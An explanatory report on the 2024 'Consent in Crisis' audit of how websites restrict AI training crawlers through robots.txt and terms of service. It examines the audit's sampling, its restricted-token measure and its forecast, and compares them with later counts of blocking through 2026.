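# Consent in Crisis: the 2024 audit of website restrictions on AI training data

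## What the audit measured and how

Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text, most of it from public web pages. Since 1994, website operators have been able to ask automated visitors, called crawlers, to stay away by publishing a text file named robots.txt. In 2023, many began to use it against AI companies. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited about 14,000 web domains (a domain is a site's address, such as nytimes.com) to measure how common these restrictions had become. For three public training datasets, they estimated that the sites behind 5 to 7% of the text had shut out at least one AI-linked crawler by April 2024, up from about 1% in mid-2023. These percentages have a specific definition and are easy to misread.

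Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, leads the Data Provenance Initiative, the volunteer collective that carried out the audit. It has more than 50 contributors in 15 countries, according to Mozilla's *AI training can undermine the open web*, and Mozilla helps to fund it. The group had already traced the licences and origins of more than 1,800 text datasets, a project summarised in MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance for AI*. But a dataset is a copy from a certain date, and site owners can change their minds afterwards, so the group next studied the source websites themselves and tracked how they changed over time.

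### From web page to training text

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their contents. Search engines depend on crawlers, and so does Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since the late 2000s and releases free snapshots roughly once a month. Anyone who wants web text for training can download those snapshots instead of crawling the web again. Dataset makers filter the snapshots first, because much of the text is useless for training, such as menus, spam, pages in the wrong language, and paragraphs repeated thousands of times.

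Google researchers built C4, the oldest of the three datasets in the audit, from a single snapshot. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes its filters, which drop lines that don't end in punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences and any page containing a word from a list of obscenities. These and a few other rules cut the English text from 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 156 billion.

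RefinedWeb is larger. To build it, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, discarded nearly 90% of Common Crawl's documents, including about half of the total because they weren't in English. This left five trillion tokens, of which they released 600 billion. They deliberately left out Wikipedia, arXiv and similar sources, expecting users to add those separately. The third dataset, described in *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), combines 2.48 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text with computer code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia.

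| Dataset | Common Crawl material | Web domains | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | April 2019 | 15.9 million | 156 billion |
| RefinedWeb | 2008 to February 2023 | 33.2 million | 5 trillion (600 billion released) |
| Dolma | January 2020 to February 2023 | 45.2 million | 3.06 trillion |

Longpre and colleagues date Dolma from May 2020 to June 2023, which looks like a misreading. Soldaini and colleagues list snapshots from "2020-05" to "2023-06", and Common Crawl numbers its snapshots by year and week, not year and month. This doesn't affect the percentages.

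Pretraining datasets are still built in much the same way. Most of the pretraining text of *Olmo 3* (2025), a newer open model from the institute that made Dolma, also comes from Common Crawl, and simple rule-based filters remove 76% of the pool.

### How robots.txt works

A site's operator puts the file at a fixed address, the site's own followed by /robots.txt, and a well-behaved crawler reads it before fetching anything else. Martijn Koster devised the scheme in 1994, though the formal standard came only in 2022, when Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, fixed the grammar. The file consists of groups. Each group opens with one or more user agents, the names by which crawlers identify themselves, and continues with rules about paths on the site. Three lines are enough to keep out GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training text, and let in Googlebot, which feeds Google's search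 engine:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: Googlebot
```

The slash after "Disallow" covers the whole site, because every path begins with a slash. Googlebot's group has no rules, and under the standard an empty group at the end of the file allows everything.

The third line isn't strictly necessary. A crawler that finds no group under its own name looks for one addressed to "*", which covers all other crawlers, and if there is no such group, no rules apply to it. This file therefore also admits Common Crawl's CCBot, the crawlers of every other AI company, and OpenAI's other crawlers, such as the one behind ChatGPT's search. To block all these crawlers, an operator has to name each one, or block "*" and then list the crawlers that are still allowed.

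A crawler that ignores robots.txt can still fetch a site's pages. Koster and colleagues describe the file's rules as requests that "are not a form of access authorization". Each company decides how to respond to a refusal. OpenAI tells site owners that disallowing GPTBot indicates that their content should not be used to train its models.

### Choosing the sites

About 10.1 million domains occur in all three datasets, too many to study individually, so Longpre and colleagues took two samples. For the head sample, they selected the 2,000 domains that contribute the most tokens to each dataset. The three lists overlap, so the combined sample has about 3,950 domains rather than 6,000. News sites, encyclopedias and forums make up a much larger share of this sample than of the wider web. Some analyses use only the 2,000 domains from C4.

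To cover the rest of the web, the audit drew 10,000 domains at random from the 10.1 million. Consent in Crisis acknowledges that this may tilt the sample towards widely used or better-quality sites, since a domain had to pass three different sets of filters to be eligible. More than three quarters of Dolma's domains had no chance of selection. C4 holds only what Common Crawl collected in April 2019, so the random sample contains no sites founded after that month and can't show whether newer sites treat AI crawlers differently from older ones.

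For a figure about a whole dataset, the researchers use the restrictions observed in the head sample directly and estimate those in the millions of other domains from the random sample. In an invented example, the head supplies 20% of a dataset's tokens and 30% of those are restricted, while only 2% of the remaining tokens are. The restricted share of the whole dataset is then 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2, or 7.6%. The long tail contributes 1.6 percentage points of that despite its low rate, because it holds 80% of the tokens.

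People labelled all of the head sample and 2,000 of the random domains. The researchers wrote instructions for themselves to label what each site is for, whether its users write the content, and whether it carries explicit or illegal material. Fourteen paid crowdworkers looked for paywalls, advertisements, images, video and audio, and collected links to each site's legal terms. They earned about $24 an hour or more, and $6,972 in total for 14,228 rows of data. If each row is one site, they spent little more than a minute on each, which is not long given that their instructions asked them to explore many pages. The researchers reviewed the work every 100 to 200 rows. Only the breakdown by type of site depends on these labels, because software read the robots.txt files for the overall figures and a language model sorted the terms of service.

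To track changes over time, Longpre and colleagues also requested one copy a month of each site's home page, legal terms and robots.txt file from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of 835 billion saved web pages. The series covers the hundred months from January 2016 to April 2024.

### The scale of restriction

They then placed each robots.txt file, separately for each crawler, on a scale of seven steps:

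1. The site has no robots.txt.
2. The file exists but restricts nothing.
3. The file contains only a sitemap, a list of the site's pages that helps search engines to index it.
4. The file contains a sitemap and a crawl delay, a request to fetch pages slowly.
5. The file closes search results and similar query pages.
6. The file closes particular directories.
7. The file closes the whole site to that crawler.

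Every page stays open up to step 4. Step 5 is routine site maintenance, since a crawler can get lost in endless search pages, and so is much of step 6. Elsewhere, the audit uses a coarser division, based on whether a file disallows a crawler from all, some or none of the site. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of image-text datasets, adopts that version.

The count of restrictions depends on which crawlers the audit includes. Longpre and colleagues tracked those of five AI developers (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta) and two nonprofit archives, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, whose copies others have used for AI training. For Google, they counted restrictions on Google-Extended, which Google set up for its AI products. They recorded restrictions on Googlebot, Google's search crawler, only for comparison, so a site that blocked only Googlebot would not count as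 restricting AI.

The appendix to Consent in Crisis names six organisations but not the Internet Archive, so it isn't quite certain whether the totals include sites that block only the Internet Archive. The difference would be small, because those sites supply at most 3.2% of the tokens in C4's head sample, which is the share from all sites that block the Internet Archive.

### Restricted tokens

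Longpre and colleagues summarise these measurements in one number, a dataset's restricted tokens. This is the share of the dataset's tokens from domains that fully block (step 7) the crawler of at least one tracked organisation.

In a hypothetical dataset of 100 tokens from three sites, site A supplies 50 tokens, and its robots.txt blocks only GPTBot. Site B supplies 30 and blocks all crawlers from one directory. Site C supplies 20 and has no robots.txt. The audit would count half the tokens as restricted, all of them from site A, even though Google's and Anthropic's crawlers may take every page there. None of site B's tokens would count as restricted, even if the blocked directory holds most of its articles.

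The measure counts a whole site as restricted if it fully blocks at least one tracked crawler, but it ignores partial blocks. Longpre and colleagues point out that their figures would be higher if they had counted partial blocks. The total is an upper limit on how much text is fully blocked for any single tracked crawler, and in the example only OpenAI's crawler reaches that limit.

The audit also counts a site as restricted if it blocks only an archive's crawler. The site's owner may well have AI in mind, since AI developers can download an archive's copies for free, but historians, journalists and researchers who don't train AI also use those copies. A ban on all crawlers ("*") also blocks the ones the audit tracks, and some of these bans may predate ChatGPT.

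C4 and RefinedWeb come entirely from Common Crawl's archive, and Dolma mostly does, so a site would have to block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, to keep its pages out of the next dataset of this kind. Blocking GPTBot has no effect on that archive. Site A, which makes up half of the invented dataset and counts as fully "restricted", would still appear in the next Common Crawl snapshot. Its pages could then enter a new dataset unless the dataset's makers chose to honour the GPTBot restriction themselves.

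The headline figure weights restrictions from April 2024 by token counts from the old crawls, which for C4 means April 2019. It estimates how much text would be closed to at least one crawler if crawlers had returned to the same sites in April 2024, obeyed robots.txt, and found text in the old proportions. It does not measure a loss from existing datasets. Every copy of C4 downloaded in 2021 still has its 156 billion tokens, including those from newspapers that have since blocked AI companies' crawlers. Common Crawl had collected all the text in question before OpenAI introduced GPTBot, so no owner could have refused that crawler by name at the time. Longpre and colleagues call it "ambiguous" whether a new restriction applies to old copies.

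The weights are also out of date. A newspaper that has doubled its online archive since 2019 still has its 2019 weight in the C4 figures, and a site that opened in 2020 has none. The true share for a crawl of the web today could be higher or lower, and there is no way to tell which from the audit.

### Gaps in the archive

The monthly record has gaps because the Wayback Machine saves sites at irregular intervals, and the intervals are longer for unpopular sites. Some of its copies are also incomplete because of crawl errors, pages that need JavaScript, or restrictions in the site's own robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues explain these limitations in Appendix E of the version they presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, later in 2024.

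That last cause could skew the audit's results, because sites that turn crawlers away may be harder to find in the archive, and those are the sites the researchers most wanted to count. It is hard to say how much this matters, since the Internet Archive may disregard instructions addressed to its crawler. Dodge and colleagues found that the Internet Archive had indexed only about 65% of the web addresses in C4, but those are individual pages, many of them obscure, and the archive is much more likely to have saved the robots.txt file of a large news site.

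Longpre and colleagues excluded domains they could not retrieve from the Wayback Machine and calculated each month's percentages over the sites that existed in that month. Changes can still be dated late. If the archive saved a file in March and next in September, a ban added in April appears in the data five months late. The researchers also warn that their 2016 shares of sites without robots.txt or terms of service may be slightly too high, because a site can appear to lack a file when the archive has no copy of it. Such gaps can blur a steep rise in restrictions among heavily visited sites, or shift it by some months, but they are a poor explanation for the rise itself. Monthly figures for the random sample are less reliable because it includes many little-visited sites.

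Other studies have used different records. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) took old robots.txt files from 15 Common Crawl snapshots between October 2022 and October 2024. Files are missing there too, because Common Crawl's crawler does not follow redirects, but the study recovered some of them by trying each address with and without "www.". *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) used its own crawler to fetch robots.txt and terms pages directly from the sites. This avoids the archive's gaps but cannot recover a file that a site's owner has already replaced.

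## What robots.txt files showed from 2016 to 2024, and since

For most of the period the audit covers, robots.txt files changed slowly. In 2016, about a fifth of the largest sites in C4 had no robots.txt file, and by 2024 almost all of them had one. Most files blocked crawlers from a few directories or search pages and left the rest of the site open. In April 2023, restricted tokens made up less than 3% of the head sample. Longpre and colleagues found that a year later the share was between 20 and 33%, depending on the dataset. Across the complete datasets, the share rose less, from about 1% to between 5 and 7%.

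### Why the rise came in 2023

Restrictions began to rise directly after OpenAI introduced GPTBot in August 2023 and Google introduced Google-Extended that September. Most of the sites that then moved to a full block already had milder rules in their robots.txt files, so their operators knew the format and only had to add two lines for each crawler.

The announcements must explain some of the rise. A website owner who objected to AI training in early 2023 could block Common Crawl's CCBot or all crawlers, but could not block only OpenAI. Some owners who added new blocks may therefore have already objected for months.

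New names can't be the whole explanation, though, because CCBot had been crawling under its own name for years. In April 2023, sites that blocked any of the tracked crawlers supplied 3% of the head sample's tokens, so those that blocked CCBot supplied at most that much. By April 2024, sites that blocked CCBot supplied 13.3% of the tokens from C4's largest sites. Their owners could have blocked it at any time, and ChatGPT had been out for eight months before GPTBot appeared. Perhaps they learned from OpenAI's instructions that they could opt out, or perhaps they decided it was worthwhile because of the lawsuits and press coverage of those months. Robots.txt files don't record the reasons for a block, and these events came too close together for monthly data to separate their effects.

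### Several percentages for one rise

The audit reports several similar-sounding figures that differ in dataset, sample, and whether they measure a level or an increase.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 5–7% | Restricted share of all tokens in April 2024, across the three datasets |
| 20–33% | The same share within the head sample |
| 28% or more | The same share for the largest sites in C4 alone |
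| 25% or more | Increase from April 2023 to April 2024 among the largest sites, as a share of their tokens |
| 26.5% | Share of domains, not tokens, among the 2,000 largest in each dataset, averaged over the three |

The estimates for the complete datasets are 5.0% for C4, 5.6% for Dolma and 6.6% for RefinedWeb. Their margins of error range from 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points, so the order of the estimates means little.

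The figures for the whole corpus are much lower than those for the head because the head is a small part of the data. The head is also where restrictions rose most steeply and where the evidence is best. Only 3.4% of randomly chosen domains had a full block. If that rate holds for all text outside the head, a total of 5% for C4 implies that the head supplies only about 7% of C4's text. Well over half of the restricted text would then come from smaller sites, where the estimate depends on a random sample.

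Longpre and colleagues also describe the year's change as an increase of more than 500% for C4 and RefinedWeb as a whole, and more than 1,000% for their largest sites. Both figures are correct, but they reflect low starting points. A 500% increase to 5.0% implies a starting point of about 0.8%, and a 1,000% increase to 28% implies one of about 2.5%. Put another way, the unrestricted share of C4 fell from about 99% to 95%.

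### News and other large sites

Sites that supply more text are more likely to block a crawler. Full blocks apply to 38.4% of the 100 largest domains, 35.0% of the largest 500 and 26.5% of the largest 2,000.

News explains much of this gradient. Newspapers and magazines make up half of the 2,000 largest domains but only about 5% of random ones. In the head sample, sites with a full block supply nearly 45% of news tokens, up from 3% a year earlier. News supplies nearly 40% of the tokens from C4's largest sites. The 45% is an average over the three datasets, but if it roughly holds for C4, news contributes about 18 of the 28 percentage points there. Longpre and colleagues name forums and social media as the other main drivers. They also cite a June 2024 count by the journalist Ben Welsh, in which more than 53% of 1,164 news publishers blocked GPTBot.

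Large sites also have more income to protect. About a quarter of the 2,000 largest domains have a paywall and more than half carry advertisements, compared with 1.6% and 5.4% of random domains. Since news sites are also the most likely to have paywalls and advertisements, these averages can't separate the effect of being a newspaper from the effect of selling subscriptions. Either way, dataset makers who obey robots.txt will collect less news and forum discussion, and a larger share of their text will come from company websites and online shops.

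Longpre and colleagues also compared the content of large sites with what people ask a chatbot to do. They used WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from a public page on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and had GPT-4o sort 1,000 of them by purpose. Fewer than 1% of the queries concerned news, although news supplies nearly 40% of the tokens from C4's largest sites. More than 30% asked for creative writing. The researchers warn against reading this as strengthening AI companies' case, under American copyright law, that chatbots don't compete with newspapers. People who use ChatGPT through Hugging Face are probably more technical than most, the conversations end in May 2024, and GPT-4o mislabelled 18% of the 50 conversations the team checked. A model may also draw on news articles to answer a question classed as general information. In July 2024, Longpre and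 colleagues presented the comparison as one of four main findings and called it "strong empirical evidence" of a mismatch. For the NeurIPS version, they moved it to an appendix and dropped the word "strong", which was appropriate because the sample was small and unusual.

### The forecast for April 2025

To extend the curve by a year, the researchers used SARIMA (seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average), a standard method for forecasting a time series from its past patterns. It predicts the next month-to-month change from recent changes, adjusts for the errors in its latest predictions, and adds any pattern that repeats at a fixed interval, such as every year. Software chose the settings by balancing each version's fit to the data against its complexity. The past curve is the only input, so the calculation includes no information about lawsuits, publishers or new crawlers.

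"Consent in Crisis" predicted that by April 2025 the restricted share of tokens would rise by another 2 to 4 percentage points overall and by 7 to 11 points in the head sample. That would be slower growth than in the previous year, when the head sample's share rose by roughly 25 points.

Longpre and colleagues state in Appendix F that the forecast holds only if nothing outside the series affects it. They call this "a very strong assumption" because court rulings, new company practices or the reactions of web users could change how many sites block crawlers. They add that SARIMA does not account for sudden events and may not suit complicated, nonlinear changes. The forecasting appendix of the July 2024 version contained none of these warnings.

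The shape of the data is a more serious problem than any of these conditions. The series has more than seven years with few full blocks, then a single jump that lasted less than a year. After such a jump, blocking might keep spreading as more owners hear about it, or it might level off once the owners who care most have acted. Both possibilities fit the data up to April 2024 equally well. Researchers can check a forecasting method with a backtest, where they hide the latest part of a series and see whether the method predicts it. The paper mentions backtests, but Appendix F shows none. A forecast of this kind made in April 2023 would almost certainly have missed the jump that followed.

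According to the text of Consent in Crisis, the forecast uses a pattern that repeats every six months, but the tables of coefficients show cycles of two months for C4, six for Dolma and sixteen for RefinedWeb. Website owners have no obvious reason to block crawlers on any of these schedules. In all three tables, the term that carries a value over from one cycle to the next is also statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the forecast is best read as a rough continuation of the existing trend.

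### Counts since April 2024

A direct test of the forecast would need the April 2025 robots.txt files of the same domains, weighted by the same token counts. Other researchers have since measured the share of sites with restrictions, which can differ widely from the share of tokens restricted. Suppose one newspaper supplies 910 tokens and nine small shops supply 10 each. If only the newspaper blocks GPTBot, 10% of the sites have a block but 91% of the tokens are restricted. The later counts also use lists of popular sites, which include banks, shops and technical services that receive heavy traffic but supply little text. A later figure of 17% of sites therefore doesn't show that restrictions have fallen from the audit's 20 to 33% of tokens.

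*Somesite I Used To Crawl*, a study by researchers at UC San Diego and the University of Chicago, followed 40,455 sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular from October 2022 to October 2024 and had a robots.txt file throughout. It counted sites that fully blocked at least one of 24 AI-related crawlers by name. General bans on all crawlers, which fewer than 2% of the sites had, did not count. The share of sites with such a block surged in late 2023, then settled at 12 to 14% among the 2,551 sites that always ranked in the top 5,000 and 8 to 10% among the others. In the top-ranked group, the share flattened during 2024 and dipped slightly at the end of the study period.

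Licensing deals explain part of the dip. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot. Many belong to publishers that had signed agreements with OpenAI, including Condé Nast, Dotdash Meredith and Stack Exchange. The publisher Future also lifted the block on more than ten of its sites, though its chief executive said it had no partnership with OpenAI. A further 79 sites explicitly allowed GPTBot. These changes would not always lower the audit's figure, because a site that allows GPTBot again but still blocks CCBot counts as fully restricted.

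Across the wider group of sites, restrictions on all the main AI crawlers began rising again after August 2024. The researchers connect this with the European Union's AI Act, which came into force that month, and with a draft code of practice that asks AI companies to follow robots.txt. The first draft appeared only in November 2024, after their data ends, so it can't have prompted the increase. The flattening among the largest sites is evidence that the 2023 rise did not continue steadily, but it covers only the first six months of the forecast year.

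The same researchers found a fault in the software that an earlier study, apparently the audit, used to interpret robots.txt files. They estimate that the software misread about 10% of the files and report that its developers have since fixed the fault. The July 2024 and NeurIPS versions of the audit give identical robots.txt figures, so either the correction did not change the reported figures or neither version includes it. An error of this size could shift the totals by several percentage points, but it is very unlikely to explain a tenfold rise within a year, because the same software read the files from before and after the rise.

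The most recent count, AnswerIndex's *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026), covers the 10,000 most popular sites on 25 November 2026. (llms.txt is a separate, proposed file that guides AI systems to a site's content.) Among the 6,368 sites whose robots.txt AnswerIndex could retrieve, 17.8% blocked CCBot and 16.8% blocked GPTBot. Fewer sites, 9.8% or less, blocked each of the crawlers that fetch pages for AI search or to answer a user's question.

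AnswerIndex first published much higher numbers, 26.1% for CCBot and 25.2% for GPTBot, and corrected them four days later. It had counted 715 sites as blocking every crawler because their servers refused requests for robots.txt. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler may treat such a refusal as if the site had no robots.txt, so AnswerIndex now leaves these sites out of the percentages. The corrected count is a fair measure of written rules, but it probably understates how many sites are closed to crawlers in practice, since a server that refuses a crawler's request for robots.txt may well refuse its other requests too.

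Blocking seems to have grown slowly since 2024. The share of popular sites that blocked one crawler, CCBot, in 2026 was larger than the share of the very largest sites that blocked at least one of the 24 crawlers in 2024. Method may explain some of the difference, because AnswerIndex includes general bans and its list isn't limited to sites that have stayed popular for years. Few sites change their rules from one week to the next. Of the 6,317 sites that AnswerIndex could compare with its count of 19 November, only 27 had changed how they treated any of the 14 crawlers it tracks.

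### Publishers that block by default

Some news publishers now block all crawlers except those they list, instead of listing the ones they want to keep out. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that Dow Jones made this change in May 2026 on The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch. The Journal lists more than 60 exceptions, including search engines and three crawlers from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. Reuters, Time and The Atlantic now use lists of permitted crawlers too, and several of News Corp's British and Australian newspapers block by default.

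Blocking all bots by default is still rare. Known Agents, a company that sells tools for monitoring and controlling bots, examined the robots.txt files of 1,000 leading English-language publishers and found that about 2% do this. The company lists more than 2,000 AI-related bots, and most publishers name only a fraction of them, so a default block saves a lot of work in keeping robots.txt files up to date.

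Publishers restrict crawlers in robots.txt for several reasons. Nolly Evans, chief development officer at Dow Jones, told Deck that the new rules signal to outside companies that they must negotiate for access. Other publishers want to slow down scrapers or reduce the load on their servers. According to Known Agents, bots accounted for about 34% of page views on more than 5,000 randomly selected websites over 90 days in 2026, and about 29% of those bots were AI-related.

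The audit's measure would barely reflect this change, because a newspaper that blocked only GPTBot in 2024 already counted as fully restricted. It would also miss barriers outside robots.txt. People Inc., another publisher, blocks unwanted bots at the server. When it began doing so by default in early 2026, the number of bots it blocked rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000.

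## Which crawlers were blocked, and how terms of service disagreed

The audit's totals for restricted tokens do not show the large differences between companies. Longpre and colleagues also give separate figures for each organisation, based on the largest sites in C4 in April 2024.

| Organisation | Names in robots.txt | Tokens from sites that block it | How often a block on another organisation comes with a block on this one |
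|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot, ChatGPT-User | 25.9% | 91.5% |
| Common Crawl | CCBot | 13.3% | 83.4% |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | 13.3% | 83.4% |
| Google (AI products) | Google-Extended | 9.8% | 72.0% |
| Anthropic (unrecognised names) | anthropic-ai, Claude-Web | 6.0% | 61.6% |
| Cohere | cohere-ai | 4.9% | 52.3% |
| Meta | FacebookBot | 4.1% | 52.2% |
| Internet Archive | ia_archiver | 3.2% | 32.3% |
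| Google Search | Googlebot | 1.0% | 17.1% |

Sites that block OpenAI supply about twice as many tokens as sites that block Common Crawl, and more than five times as many as sites that block Cohere, a smaller developer of language models.

The last column is a conditional figure. Of the owners who block at least one other organisation, 91.5% also block OpenAI. The share of all sites that block OpenAI is lower, because most sites block nobody.

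The two columns can't be based on the same count. If sites that block OpenAI supply 25.9% of the tokens and sites that block Common Crawl supply 13.3%, then at most 13.3 / 25.9, or 51%, of the tokens closed to OpenAI can also be closed to Common Crawl, but the table gives 83.4%. The conditional figures probably count sites instead of tokens, or come from a different sample, but *Consent in Crisis* doesn't specify.

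### Why some companies escaped

Longpre and colleagues think that owners often leave Cohere, Meta and smaller developers off their block lists because they don't know about these crawlers or can't keep the lists up to date. But they take the low figures for Google Search and the Internet Archive as a sign that many owners still welcome search engines and archives while trying to keep AI companies out. Both readings are plausible, but a robots.txt file doesn't show whether the owner forgot a crawler or left it out on purpose. Some owners may have objected to OpenAI more than to anyone else.

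Whatever the reason, the less famous companies benefit. If every developer obeyed robots.txt, Cohere could fully or partly crawl sites with 95% of the tokens in this sample, while OpenAI could do so for only 74%. OpenAI could also get some of the blocked text from Common Crawl's archive. At least 12.6% of the tokens (25.9 minus 13.3) come from sites that block OpenAI's crawlers but not Common Crawl's, which is almost half of the text closed to OpenAI.

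By 2025 the differences between companies looked smaller. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, fetched robots.txt files from the million most visited websites that September. Of these sites, 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, 9.5% CCBot, 9.1% ClaudeBot and 8.9% Google-Extended. Part of the narrowing comes from the method, because these are shares of sites and many of the sites block crawlers in general; 4.0% blocked even Googlebot. Subtracting that 4.0% from each figure as a rough correction leaves OpenAI's rate about a third higher than Google's, whereas in the audit it was more than two and a half times as high. Site owners, or the people who write the lists they copy, had probably added more crawlers by then.

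The order is similar in the robots.txt files behind one image-text dataset, where *How Do Data Owners Say No?* found GPTBot about 1.6 times as often as CCBot and 2.6 times as often as Google-Extended. That count covers only the 50 largest base domains, so a few big hosts strongly influence it.

Licensing deals have since reversed the pattern at some publishers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Washington Post, Bild and Le Monde, among others, admitted OpenAI's crawlers while explicitly refusing its competitors' crawlers. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new web protocol, cites data from the internet company Cloudflare showing that GPTBot is both the AI crawler that sites most often disallow and the one they most often explicitly allow.

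### Blocks on the wrong name

A robots.txt rule that names a crawler works only if the crawler uses that name. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites disallowed "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web" but not ClaudeBot, the crawler that Anthropic documents. This can't be a percentage of all 14,000 sites, because 4.5% would be 630 sites and the audit counted only 260 mentions of anthropic-ai and 89 of Claude-Web. It is presumably a percentage of the largest sites.

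Reuters and Condé Nast were among the sites that blocked the wrong crawlers, according to 404 Media's *Websites are Blocking the Wrong AI Scrapers* (2024). Several developers told 404 Media that site owners copy blocklists from one another without checking that each crawler exists. Many News Corp sites, for example, blocked "Perplexity-ai", but the AI search company Perplexity calls its crawler PerplexityBot.

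The audit calls the origin of the two Anthropic names unclear and reports that Anthropic denied using them. But Anthropic told 404 Media that both were its own former crawlers, no longer in use. On 30 July 2024 it added that it had configured ClaudeBot to obey existing rules addressed to either name. If so, the owners' outdated files did block ClaudeBot from then on. The NeurIPS version of the audit, published months later, still calls the names' origin unclear.

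Old crawler names stay in robots.txt files for a long time. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found Claude-Web in 5.2% of the robots.txt files that had rules for particular crawlers. They list it as the crawler that fetches pages for Claude's users, but Anthropic now uses the name Claude-User for that job.

Cohere's figure has a similar weakness. Longpre and colleagues describe "cohere-ai" as an unofficial crawler name that site owners had widely adopted, so the 4.9% is the share of tokens from sites that tried to block Cohere, which may differ from the share Cohere would have left uncrawled. Meta's figure covers only FacebookBot. The company introduced another crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, in July 2024, and a rule that blocks only FacebookBot does not name it.

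Anthropic's 13.3% needs the most caution. Both this figure and Anthropic's conditional figure of 83.4% are identical to Common Crawl's, even though Longpre and colleagues count only 45 mentions of ClaudeBot in the audited robots.txt files, against 5,005 of CCBot. Their notes on each crawler offer a likely explanation. Anthropic's policy at the time was to honour blocks on CCBot as well as on ClaudeBot, so the researchers may have counted every site that blocked CCBot as blocking Anthropic too. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't comment on the match. If it is right, the 13.3% is a fair estimate of how much text Anthropic had promised not to crawl, but a poor measure of how many site owners meant to block Anthropic. Anthropic's current instructions for site owners don't mention CCBot or the two old names.

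### Sorting the terms of service

Most large sites also publish terms of service, the legal conditions for using their content. In 2016, about 80% of the largest C4 sites had no terms page that the researchers could find in the archive, and by 2024 almost all had one. Longpre and colleagues had OpenAI's model GPT-4o read these pages and answer three questions about each site:

- **Crawling and AI:** do the terms ban both, only crawling, only AI, either one under certain conditions, or neither?
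- **Licence:** may others use the content commercially, only under conditions, or only for personal, non-commercial or research purposes?
- **Competition:** do the terms forbid using the content for a competing service, redistributing it, both, or neither?

GPT-4o also had to quote the passage each answer was based on. To check the answers, the researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen sites by hand for each question. GPT-4o's labels matched theirs on 92 of the 100 sites for competition, 89 for crawling and AI, and 85 for licences.

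These scores are probably too favourable. The researchers revised their instructions to the model until its answers matched hand-labelled examples well enough, and they appear to have used the same examples for the final scores. The test sites also came from the random sample, where only 15.7% of sites have restrictive terms. If the 100 test sites were typical, a program that always answered "no restrictions" would have been right about 84 times. The audit has no separate score for the large sites, which often have restrictive terms and were a harder case.

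### How much of C4 do terms restrict?

The audit's abstract says that terms of service restrict crawling for "a full 45%" of C4, while a table in the paper gives an estimate of 43.2% ± 15.2 points (28% to 58%). The estimates for the other two datasets are 52.3% ± 15.4 points for Dolma and 52.8% ± 30.3 points for RefinedWeb.

The researchers calculated these ranges with a bootstrap. They repeatedly drew new samples from their sample of sites, computed the percentage each time, and took the range that contained 95% of the results. The range is wide when the percentage depends heavily on which sites are drawn.

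Differences in site size probably explain the wide margin. The estimate depends mostly on the random sample, and the sites in it differ enormously in size. If one site holds a hundred times as much text as another, its terms count a hundred times as much, so the estimate changes sharply depending on whether the sample includes it. The sample was also smaller than the one for robots.txt, because people had collected terms pages for only 2,000 of the random sites. With 2,000 sites of equal size, the margin would have been about 2 points. About 40 such sites would give a margin of 15.2 points, and about 10 would give RefinedWeb's margin.

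So the 45% is a rough estimate, and the range doesn't include GPT-4o's mistakes. Terms still clearly restrict far more of C4 than robots.txt does, since even the low end of 28% is several times the 5.0% that robots.txt fully blocks.

Crawling restrictions in terms of service rose by 26 to 53% in relative terms across the three datasets in the year to April 2024. C4 reached 43.2%, so it must have started between about 28 and 34%, an increase of about 9 to 15 percentage points. Longpre and colleagues forecast another 6 to 10 points by April 2025. They used the same method as for robots.txt, but the historical data were rougher because gaps in the Wayback Machine affect terms pages more visibly.

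In April 2024, terms of service that banned crawling covered 59.7% of the tokens from C4's largest sites, but terms that explicitly banned AI use covered only about 4%. The other terms were general bans on automated copying, which an owner could have written years earlier to stop price-comparison sites or spammers. Clauses about generative AI became common only in 2024.

### Comparing the two documents

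Longpre and colleagues then compared each site's terms with its robots.txt. Their table has eight categories of terms, which this report groups into three. All figures are shares of the tokens from C4's largest sites.

| robots.txt | Terms ban crawling | Terms set other limits | Terms set no limits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully blocks a tracked crawler | 11.3% | 3.3% | 6.3% | 20.9% |
| Partly blocks one | 13.3% | 8.8% | 14.0% | 36.1% |
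| Restricts nothing | 35.1% | 2.4% | 5.6% | 43.1% |
| Total | 59.7% | 14.5% | 25.9% | 100% |

Terms of service ban crawling for 59.7% of the text in this sample. That includes only 11.3% of the sample where robots.txt also fully blocks at least one tracked crawler, and 35.1% where robots.txt restricts nothing. A crawler that reads only robots.txt would therefore collect more than a third of the sample's text from sites whose terms forbid crawling.

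The paper's text describes the 35.1% as websites that "have no robots.txt file", but in the audit's own data almost every large C4 site had one by 2024. The bottom row of the cross-table covers sites without robots.txt restrictions, most of which must have a file that restricts nothing. The figure is also a share of tokens, not websites.

The text makes a similar mistake about the opposite case, the 20.3% it describes as having a restrictive robots.txt but no terms of service. Almost all of these sites must have a terms page that lacks relevant restrictions. For 14.0 of the 20.3 percentage points, robots.txt blocks only part of the site, which need not conflict with the terms because partial blocks are often routine site maintenance. The other 6.3 points are full blocks, but even those sites' terms only lack a relevant restriction.

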